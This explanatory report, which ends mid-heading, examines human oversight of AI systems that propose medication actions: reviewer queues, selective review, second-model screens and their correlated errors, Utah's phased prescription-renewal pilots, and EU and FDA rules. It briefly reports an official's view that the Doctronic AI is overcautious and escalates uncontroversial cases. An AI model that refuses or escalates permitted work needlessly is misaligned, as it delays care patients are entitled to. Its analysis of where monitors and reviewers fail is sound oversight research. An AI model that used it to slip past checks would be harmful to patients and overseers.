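| 80% | 2 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 37 seconds |
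| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The six reviewers in the worked example have 42 hours between them for just under 42 hours of work, so their load is about 99%. Adding two reviewers would reduce the load to 74% and the average wait to about 5 seconds. A hospital that divides total review time by shift length to set staffing will therefore hire too few people.

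Even these figures are optimistic, because hospital orders cluster at certain times of day. Suppose 1,500 proposals arrive in the hour after the morning ward round. Six reviewers can check 720 in that time, so 780 are left over and the last proposal to arrive waits 65 minutes. If that proposal is for breakfast insulin, the patient has either eaten without it or is still waiting to eat. The glucose reading is also out of date by then, so the system has to make a new proposal, which lengthens the queue.

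According to *SARC*, review is too slow if the wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action. For a dose that a robot holds until approval, the more useful limit is how long the patient can safely wait for the dose. A hospital could set that limit for each medicine and move a proposed dose to the front of the review queue as its limit approaches.

Errors that get past reviewers also lengthen queues, because someone has to deal with the consequences. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of tasks come back and need over two hours of extra work. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without it, because the occasional long task delays those behind it. The AI shortens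 the wait only when the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time without it.

Their model also predicts that reviewers who try to use their time sensibly will check less when the queue is long, since every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one calculation, as risky drafts became more common and the queue grew, the reviewer's best policy changed from skipping drafts with less than an 11% chance of error to skipping those with less than a 33% chance. This result comes from mathematics, not from observing real reviewers, but it fits what happened at the software company. It also means that telling overloaded staff to be more careful will probably achieve little.

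### Comparing the responses

The table shows what several responses would achieve at 50,000 proposals a day. Every row assumes that reviewers have 30 seconds per proposal and catch 70% of the errors in the proposals they review.

| Response | Reviewers | Wrong actions reaching patients each day |
|---|---|---|
| Review every proposal | 60 | 30 |
| Lower the error rate tenfold and review every proposal | 60 | 3 |
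| Cap the system at 5,000 proposals | 6 | 3, plus staff's errors in the other 45,000 decisions |
| Review a tenth that holds 91% of the errors | 6 | 36 |
| Review a tenth chosen blindly | 6 | 93 |
| Lower the error rate tenfold and review a tenth that holds 91% of the errors | 6 | About 4 |

Hiring more reviewers protects the catch rate but does not offset the growth in errors. Naito calculates that if review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito's paper is about patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit material. Naito suggests that a hospital with a fixed staff may be able to keep up because its caseload limits the volume of outputs. But caseload is only a partial limit, because a system can make more proposals about each patient.

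Lowering the error rate reduces harm but not review time, and reviewers would undo part of the gain if they became less watchful.

Capping each reviewer's workload is the most dependable way to protect reviewers' time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk, and tracking how long items have been in the queue, the time spent on each item and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or get more reviewers.

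The harm a cap does depends on which proposals it removes. If the system proposes the same unchanged dose every hour, dropping the repeats does no harm. If the cap means staff have to write 45,000 orders by hand, they will make mistakes too, and some patients may have to wait. A hospital should look for unnecessary proposals before it limits useful ones.

### Choosing which proposals to review

Reviewing only some proposals works well if the hospital can identify the risky ones. Suppose six reviewers check 5,000 of the 50,000 proposals. If these include 91 of the 100 wrong ones, the reviewers catch about 64 and 36 get through, only slightly more than the 30 that get through when 60 people review everything. But 5,000 proposals chosen at random will include only about ten wrong ones. Reviewers will catch about seven of those, and 93 wrong proposals will get through in total.

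Finding 91% of the errors by reviewing a tenth of the proposals may be unrealistic. Johns, Guendouz and colleagues (2025) trained two models, neither a language model, on four years of prescriptions from the University Hospital of Strasbourg. Pharmacists there had intervened on 12.7% of about 2.06 million prescription lines. The models used the drug, its route, the department, and the patient's age and blood results to predict which lines would need an intervention.

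The model that did better overall found 46% of the lines on which pharmacists had intervened and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. At those rates, it would send about 8% of all lines to a pharmacist. If the selected tenth in the example held 46 of the 100 errors, 68 errors would get through.

The paper also reports that a different cut-off would find 98% of the lines needing intervention and correctly clear 95% of the rest. These figures would give a Youden index (the two shares added together, minus one) of 0.93, but the paper gives 0.67 for the same cut-off. A hospital should not rely on the 98% until someone has resolved the discrepancy.

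The model learned from pharmacists' interventions, so a line counted as correct if the pharmacist missed the error. A selection model trained this way may be good at finding familiar errors but poor at finding those that reviewers already overlook. In addition, doctors made the Strasbourg errors, and a generative model may make different kinds.

Fixed rules are a simpler way to select orders for review. A poster from Vanderbilt University Medical Center lists orders that never need a pharmacist's check, such as contrast agents for scans, infant formula and unchanged dialysis plans. In its adult hospital, pharmacists always check antibiotics that act throughout the body and orders with a high-importance warning. But such rules can't pick out the one dangerous order among hundreds of similar ones.

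Hospitals may not be free to choose how much to review. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* notes that inspectors of US hospitals expect a pharmacist to review nearly all orders in advance, with exceptions such as emergencies where waiting could harm the patient.

The choice of which outputs to review first should depend on the likely harm from an error as well as its probability. Multiplying the two, as in the break-even formula, puts a heparin order with a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake ahead of a vitamin order with a 2% chance of a harmless one.

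*When Silence Signals Safety*, a February 2026 editorial, warns that staff may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that an order is correct. When only selected orders are reviewed, a nurse might assume that a pharmacist has checked a dose that no human has seen. Each unreviewed order should therefore carry a visible label such as "not reviewed by a pharmacist". The hospital also needs to check a random sample of the unselected orders, because otherwise it can't tell whether the selected tenth contains 91 of the errors or 46.

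### Using a second model as a screen

A second language model could read all 50,000 proposals and send the suspicious ones to the six reviewers. It would not get tired and could read each patient's full notes. Suppose it flagged 91 of the 100 wrong proposals and 2% of the correct ones. Reviewers would need nine hours to check the roughly 1,090 flagged proposals. As in the earlier example, 36 errors would get through, but two reviewers could do the work.

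The second model may miss the same errors as the first. Developers train most language models on much of the same text, so if a rare dose is absent from it, neither model is likely to give the dose correctly. The models can also share an error because they share an input. If the record gives an outdated weight, or a nurse's note about fasting never reached the system, even a perfect second model would not flag the error. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors have causes like these and the screen flags the other 40. Reviewers catch 28 of those, so 72 of the 100 errors get through.

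Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both models with more accurate ones may therefore make their errors rarer but more alike.

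Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for instance on whether one followed from the other. The number of independent votes that k models are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors. With r at 0.391, nine models are worth 9 ÷ 4.13 ≈ 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time. A hospital that skipped human review whenever several models agreed could be making a serious mistake.

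The overlap between models' errors varies by task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models tested failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics benchmark, but that there was no question they all got wrong in a sample of 130 from a science benchmark. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for medication orders. A hospital can measure the overlap by giving the second model a set of the first model's known errors and counting how many it flags. Random planted errors would be a poorer test, because the second model might easily catch mistakes that the first would never make.

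The screen will probably be more useful if it has information that the first model lacked. For example, it could receive the patient's weight directly from the bed's scale, or the kitchen's list of fasting patients. A fixed rule that compares these with the proposal may work better than another language model.

### Monitoring a capability across many uses

A hospital may use one model for dozens of tasks, and each would need its own monitoring. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead monitoring the abilities these tasks share, such as summarising, translating or extracting facts. If the same model writes discharge summaries, consultation notes and patient instructions, the hospital would pool the errors from all three.

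Pooling errors across tasks makes a small problem easier to detect. Suppose that each of the three tasks normally has two serious omissions a week, and one week each has four. A single task would have four or more by chance in about one week out of seven, so four would probably not alarm anyone. But the three together have 12 instead of the usual six, and a total of 12 or more would happen by chance only about once in 50 weeks. In an example that Kellogg and colleagues give, the pooled errors show that the model omits information when its input is too long, and one fix solves the problem for all three tasks.

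They suggest that automated checks and judge models screen the output frequently, and that people examine the flagged cases. Kohli's results show why the judge models would need regular comparison with human verdicts. The proposal is untested, and most of its measures are not specific to medicines.

It would also be a poor substitute for human approval of each high-risk dose. Kellogg and colleagues say that very high-risk uses, such as models that recommend treatment without a human in the loop, will still need individual oversight. Pooled figures can hide a fault that affects only a small group, such as patients on dialysis, so the hospital should track doses for such groups separately.

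## Relaxing review in stages, as Utah's prescription pilots do

Staff could relax review in stages, approving every proposal while a model is new, checking its work afterwards once it has a good record, and eventually reading only a sample. Utah is trying this outside hospitals, with prescriptions that patients request online. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain rules for 12 months so that a company can test a new service. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, names four companies with medical pilots of this kind: Doctronic, Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI.

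### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic's pilot came first and has the most public data. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed this agreement in October 2025, although its title includes the word "draft". The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns can use A.I. to renew their drug prescriptions* (2026) reported in January 2026 that the service was available in the state.

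A patient who is running out of blood pressure tablets proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the bottle or label. The software reads the name, drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the request goes to a doctor licensed in Utah. Otherwise the AI asks what the medicine is for, whether it still works, what other medicines she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either renews the prescription or sends the request to a doctor.

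The AI can renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for medicines on a list of about 190. It can't start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must escalate cases that fall outside the guidelines, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

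Review relaxes in three phases. In Phase One, a doctor checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, the AI sends renewals for the next 1,000 patients directly to the pharmacy, and doctors review all of them afterwards. In Phase Three, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor. But it doesn't set a score that the AI must reach before moving on, so two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the AI had passed.

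### Which phase the pilot has reached

The agreement counts the first 250 patients across the whole service. But Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gave the same rule in November and said the next 1,000 requests in each group would be reviewed afterwards. The office's director can amend the safety plan in writing, so the state probably tightened the rule after signing the agreement.

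The agreement's list sorts the medicines into at least nine classes, such as heart drugs, mental health drugs and anticoagulants. If these are the groups used for counting, doctors must approve at least 2,250 requests before the last group leaves Phase One, and a group with few requests could stay there for years. Counting by group seems right to me, because a single count across the whole service could hide how little evidence there is about a less common drug. Under a single count, the AI could start renewing anticoagulants without prior approval even if only eight of the first 250 patients took one.

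The pilot still appears to be in Phase One. The state confirmed this in April 2026, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported the same seven months into the pilot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July doctors were still reviewing all orders and the company expected full automation soon. No one appears to have announced Phase Two since then. The original 12 months ran out in October, but Nonalgorithmic described the service as available in November, so the state has presumably granted the one extension the agreement allows.

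### Agreement rates and safety flags

In Doctronic's early results, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with it in 91% of cases at first and in 97% after a second review. Fierce Healthcare notes that these were the company's own doctors.

The rise from 91% to 97% means that the second review settled about two-thirds of the disagreements in the AI's favour, which may well have been correct. But the state describes it as a review of disagreements, and reviewing only those cases can't lower the score. If the first doctor approved a bad renewal out of habit, both figures count it as agreement.

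The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable standard for everyday judgements, such as whether a patient should see a doctor first, but a poor measure of safety, because a minor disagreement about timing counts as much as renewing an anticoagulant for someone with a bleeding ulcer.

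The Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER have since obtained more of the data, according to Nonalgorithmic's summary of their 22 October 2026 report. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. In 13 of the renewals under review, both doctors disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

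These counts are hard to reconcile with the earlier percentages. Recommending renewal for 72% of 2,317 requests would mean about 1,670 renewals, nearly three times the number the AI completed. The two sets of figures probably measure different things. For instance, the 72% may exclude requests that failed the identity or prescription checks, and some patients may have quit before the end.

The rate of flags also depends on how many cases doctors reviewed. The 13 flags would be 2.2% of cases if doctors reviewed 600 renewals, or 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. Some of the flags may have been minor. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that no disagreement had been rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious incident. But most of the 13 flags may have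 come after that report.

Doctronic has also said there were no adverse events. This is compatible with 13 safety flags, because in Phase One a doctor can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The lack of adverse events is therefore evidence about the AI and the doctor together. To learn how the AI would do alone, the state has to look at what the doctors stopped.

Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, told reporters the system has been too cautious and often escalates uncontroversial cases. For a new system, too much caution is better than too little, but it means the AI's record comes mainly from easier cases. If Doctronic loosens the escalation rules, the AI will start to decide requests it used to hand over, and its earlier record will provide little evidence of how well it handles them.

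### What a clean record can prove

If a share p of the AI's renewals contain a serious error and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no such error in n cases is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, which is where the 3/n rule comes from.

Nolla Health's pilot follows the same rule. It began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) confirms that doctors must review every case for now.

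| Point in the pilot | Cases so far | Highest serious error rate still plausible if all were clean |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla stops approval before issue | 100 | 3% |
| Doctronic stops approval before issue | 250 | 1.2% |
| Nolla stops reviewing every case | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic stops reviewing every case | 1,250 | 0.24% |

Even after a perfect Phase One, Doctronic's AI could have a serious error rate of up to 1.2%. At that rate, the 1,000 renewals in Phase Two would include 12 serious errors, all of which would go to a pharmacy before a doctor saw them. A rate of 0.24% would still mean 24 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals.

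Nolla's AI has the harder task, because it can't rely on an earlier doctor's prescription, yet it needs fewer approved cases. This is defensible, since a cream is much less likely than a heart drug to do serious harm, and the patient can stop using it if it irritates the skin. But the same reasoning counts against a single threshold for all of Doctronic's medicines, which include both vitamin D and apixaban, an anticoagulant that can cause fatal bleeding. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors also review the first 250 requests in Legion Health's pilot, which renews psychiatric medicines.

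Doctronic would need about 30,000 renewals without a serious error to show that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000. At the pace of the first nine months, that would take almost ten years, even if every request counted toward the total.

These limits also assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 70%, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean Phase One rises from 1.2% to about 1.7% (1.2% ÷ 0.7). In one simulation, nurses working alone caught 9% of wrong weight-based doses. If reviewers did no better, the limit after 250 apparently clean cases would be 13%.

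Early results also justify relaxing review only if the AI and its patients stay the same. In its safety plan, Doctronic promises to update the AI regularly and use clinical outcomes in its training. This may improve the system, but the version in Phase Three may not be the one that doctors checked in Phase One. The patients may change too, because early users are probably more comfortable with technology than later ones and may describe their symptoms more clearly.

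### What a monthly sample can find

Once Phase Three begins, doctors will never review most renewals. Suppose ten of a month's renewals are wrong and doctors review a random 5% of that month's total. Each wrong renewal has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the sample includes none of the ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that it includes at least one is about 40%, and it rises to about 65% if doctors review 10%.

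If the doctors catch 70% of the errors they read, the chances of noticing at least one fall to about 30% and 52%. They will still notice a steady problem eventually. If the AI makes ten wrong renewals every month, a 5% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one within six months, but by then the AI will have made 60 errors.

The number of cases reviewed matters more than the percentage. At the pilot's pace of about 257 requests a month, a 5% sample is 13 requests. If reviewers find no errors in those 13, the true error rate could plausibly still be as high as about 20%. A service with 10,000 renewals a month would check 500, and finding no errors in them would lower that upper limit to 0.6%. A hospital should therefore choose the number of cases it needs and then work out the percentage. To keep the upper limit at 1% each month, it needs 300 cases without errors, more than the pilot's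 total monthly requests.

The sample also has to be at least partly random. Doctronic's plan adds a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, which could show whether the AI is too cautious, but not which renewals it should have escalated and didn't. Reviewing every anticoagulant renewal and a random sample of everything else would be a better use of the doctors' time.

Timing is another weakness, because by the end of the month a patient may have taken most of a 30-day supply. Phase Two is safer in this respect because doctors must review each renewal soon after the AI issues it. Many patients will still have a few old tablets left, so a doctor who checks the same day could often cancel a bad renewal before the patient takes any of it. The agreement doesn't set a deadline for this review and should add one.

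### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its members argued that every refill requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. They warned that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

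The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was approving every renewal in Phase One, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the board, which is only advisory, to look at the data with them.

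This is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension. It doesn't settle whether the AI should later renew prescriptions without prior approval, which is what the pilot is for. It's also hard to hold the state to its promise to act on missed benchmarks, because the agreement sets no pass marks.

Other doctors are divided. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published by JAMA Health Forum, describes the pilot as a measured step with meaningful safeguards. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the pilot "a flawed regulatory playbook". In June the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

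### Information that the system cannot see

The most serious criticism is about information missing in every phase. Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026 that public materials do not show that the system has access to patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes their conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, a rule to escalate patients with failing kidneys cannot work if the system never receives their kidney results. The AI asks whether patients have had the tests they need, but a patient can truthfully answer "yes" without knowing the results.

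This also weakens the evidence from Phase One. A reviewing doctor who sees only the patient's answers and the pharmacy records may approve the same bad renewal as the AI, and the case will count as agreement. Doing more of these reviews would not reveal the problem. The patient's usual doctor might have the missing result, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that this doctor is not told about the renewal.

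The state took up the question in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. It acknowledges that a full health record could show recent blood tests, new diagnoses, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug, none of which a pharmacy record reliably shows. It also concedes that this information matters most in the treatment of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's pilot covers. The office considered three options:

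- Option A would require either access to the patient's record or a free video or phone appointment with a Doctronic clinician.
- Option B would recommend one of these to every patient, but let patients decline both and record their reasons.
- Option C would change nothing.

The office chose Option B, arguing mainly that ordinary renewals often rest on no better information. Covering doctors approve refill requests in batches, telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people they have never treated, and pharmacists in Utah can, without the prescriber's approval, give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed. People who can't get a renewal may also stop taking a medicine they need. The memorandum cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

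The comparison is partly fair. An AI with access to pharmacy records may be no worse informed than a doctor hurrying through a long queue of requests. But a pharmacist may know the patient and can see them at the counter, as the office itself points out. An emergency refill is also a temporary measure, while Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90 days.

Two of the office's other arguments are weaker. It says Option A would shut out many people, and notes that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But those people could still take the free appointment, so Option A would exclude only people who can't or won't do either. The office also says the list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure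 drug, both of which need blood tests for safe use, as Nonalgorithmic notes.

The memorandum's own safeguards support the same conclusion. For apixaban and two similar medicines, it proposes that the AI ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery before each refill, and escalate if the patient answers yes to any question. It also calls for current laboratory results on file, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and further reviews twice a year. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These rules are sensible, but they amount to Option A for part of the list. The office also recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and the state has since done so.

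Option A therefore seems better to me for any medicine whose safe dose depends on a test result, and Option B for the rest. A patient renewing an antihistamine loses little if the AI can't see her kidney results.

Jaiswal and colleagues also worry about who is responsible for a mistake. When a doctor wrongly renews a medicine, the patient can identify a person with a licence, a supervising board and an insurer. In an automated renewal, responsibility could fall on the developer, the doctor who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms of service. The researchers found that those terms deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require arbitration. In May the office had proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the damages cap, which was the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The slides for the medical board list clearer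 liability terms among the pilot's improvements, so the wording may have changed since the researchers read it.

Responsibility for renewals becomes less clear as review relaxes. In Phase One, a doctor approves each patient's renewal, but in Phase Three most patients' renewals will not have a doctor's approval. The state should therefore require the company, before each change of phase, to name the person or organisation that will be responsible for unreviewed renewals.

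### When to move forward, hold or go back

A hospital that wants to relax review in stages has to set its own pass marks, because Utah's agreement has none. It can start by deciding the highest rate of serious errors it would accept for each group of medicines. The table shows how many cases with no detected serious error it would then need.

| Highest acceptable rate | Cases needed if reviewers catch every error | Cases needed if they catch 70% |
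|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | About 430 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | About 4,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | About 43,000 |

A limit of 1% might suit acne creams, but 0.01% would be more reasonable for anticoagulants. In practice, doctors would then keep approving every anticoagulant renewal.

To move to the next stage, a system should need more than a run of cases in which reviewers found no errors. The reviewers should have had each patient's full record, and tests with planted errors should have measured what share of mistakes they catch. All the cases should come from the same version of the system and the same group of medicines. The hospital should also be able to reverse a wrong decision in time, since reviewing it afterwards can't protect a patient from a tenfold overdose of insulin. The insulin robot's injections would therefore stay at the approval stage however good its record became.

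A trial can continue after one serious error. With one error in n cases, the upper limit on the serious error rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a hospital aiming for 0.1% would need 4,700 cases instead of 3,000, before any correction for missed errors. The hospital should write this rule down at the start, because if it keeps extending the trial until the results look good, it will sometimes pass an unsafe system by luck.

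**Holding** is the right choice when the evidence is incomplete. A group with 80 cases should stay at its current stage, even if the service as a whole has thousands. The hospital should also hold if it doesn't know what share of errors its reviewers catch, or if they have started approving renewals too quickly to have read them. Holding mainly takes up reviewers' time. It also delays patients somewhat, but this usually matters little when a renewal can wait a few hours.

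**Going back** has to be faster than going forward. The following events should return a group of medicines to approval before issue:

- An unreviewed decision kills or seriously injures someone, or would have done so if nobody had noticed in time.
- The random sample contains more errors than the hospital's limit allows.
- Reviewers' catch rate on planted errors falls below the minimum.
- The developer changes the model, the prompt or the escalation rules.
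- The system loses a source of data, such as its connection to laboratory results.

If the cause could affect every medicine, as a lost data connection could, the whole service should return to stricter review. Staff should then search the log for other patients affected and contact them. After a change to the system, the count of cases without errors restarts, although a developer could shorten the wait by rerunning old cases through the new version and having doctors check any decisions that changed.

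Utah's agreement lets the state amend the pilot or end it at any time, for any reason. It has no rule that automatically returns a group of medicines to an earlier phase, so officials would have to decide under pressure, with patients already depending on the service. A hospital can avoid this by authorizing a pharmacist or doctor on duty to move a group of medicines back to an earlier phase without the developer's consent.

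A service that has to return to an earlier phase of review must also have enough doctors to staff it. Six doctors might have approved 5,000 renewals a day in that phase, but they could not approve them all if the service had since grown to 50,000 a day. The service would then have to limit new requests and send the remaining patients to their usual doctors until the problem is fixed.

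## Meeting the law and settling who answers for an error

Utah can relax review in stages because it has suspended some of its own rules. A hospital without such a waiver has to follow the ordinary law, which as of December 2026 rarely requires a person to approve each dose. More often, it requires that a person be able to understand, overrule and stop the system. In principle, a robot that injects insulin on its own could meet that standard if a nurse stands by with a stop button.

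### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended to July 2026, tells manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

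- Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions. A nurse supervising the insulin robot would need to know that its model sometimes misses notes about fasting.
- Stay aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. "Within limits" on the robot's screen means only that the dose is below the ward's maximum, not that it suits the patient.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
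- Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The clause on automation bias requires very little. Doctors trained in AI still followed a language model's flawed suggestions, so a manufacturer could make every nurse aware of this bias without increasing the share of errors they catch.

None of the five clauses requires approval before the system acts. Another paragraph of Article 14 does, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The legislators could therefore have written an approval rule for medicine, and evidently chose not to.

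Approval may still be necessary in practice for some actions. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy. Nobody can reverse an injection, so a nurse's power to override a dose of insulin is of little use once the robot has given it. A manufacturer would therefore struggle to show that oversight of the robot was effective without an approval step, though no court has ruled on this.

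The Act's other requirements include risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that human oversight is meant for risks that remain after the manufacturer has met them. So a manufacturer can't excuse an inaccurate model by saying that a nurse will check its output.

The hospital has duties of its own under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, report serious incidents and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. The requirement for support could matter a lot in a dispute, because a pharmacist who has to approve 800 orders in a shift may have the necessary competence and authority but lack the necessary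 support.

### When the EU's rules will apply to medical devices

An AI medical device counts as high-risk if the AI is the device or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess the device before sale (RAPS's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI*). Most AI devices fall into class IIa or above under EU device law and therefore need such an assessment (Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA*). The insulin robot would almost certainly need one. A cart that only carries locked drawers may not be a medical device.

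These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

The regulation also has an exemption for older designs. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a robot before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private hospital could therefore buy a new robot in 2031 to which Article 14 doesn't apply. Replacing the robot's language model looks like a significant change, but manufacturers will have a reason to argue otherwise.

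The Commission might also narrow Article 14 before it takes effect. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the overlapping parts of the AI Act there. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital's duties are less likely to be reduced than the manufacturer's. For now, the Act's requirements will apply directly to medical devices, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a statement from Team-NB, the association of bodies that assess devices.

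A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for AI devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). The proposal has not passed. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU.

### How the FDA separates advice from a device

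In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some software that advises clinicians escapes the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains where the agency draws the line. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It interprets a 2016 statute but is not itself binding. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

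1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as the stream of readings from a glucose sensor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

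Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the full text, sets out what independent review involves. The software or its labelling should state its purpose and users, the information it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and what data they used. With each recommendation, it should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing or unexpected. The most important information should come first, to avoid overloading the reader. To follow this advice, the insulin robot's screen would have to show "fasting status unknown".

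Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, add that urgency increases automation bias. The 2022 guidance placed urgency under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the move did not change the overall approach, and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

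In one example from the guidance, software that flags a patient's low potassium when a doctor orders the heart drug digoxin can be exempt. In another, software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote for high-risk patients is a device because it directs a specific treatment in an emergency.

Under the guidance, software that offers a single recommendation fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A language model that recommended vancomycin in this way might therefore be used on a ward without FDA review, if its developer could explain the basis for each recommendation well enough. This condition is hard for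 a generative model to meet, because its written explanation may not describe how it produced the answer.

A hospital should not treat the exemption as evidence that a product is safe. The exemption depends on whether a clinician could review the recommendation, and the guidance sets no minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch. It says only that some developers may need to test usability.

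### AI that prescribes

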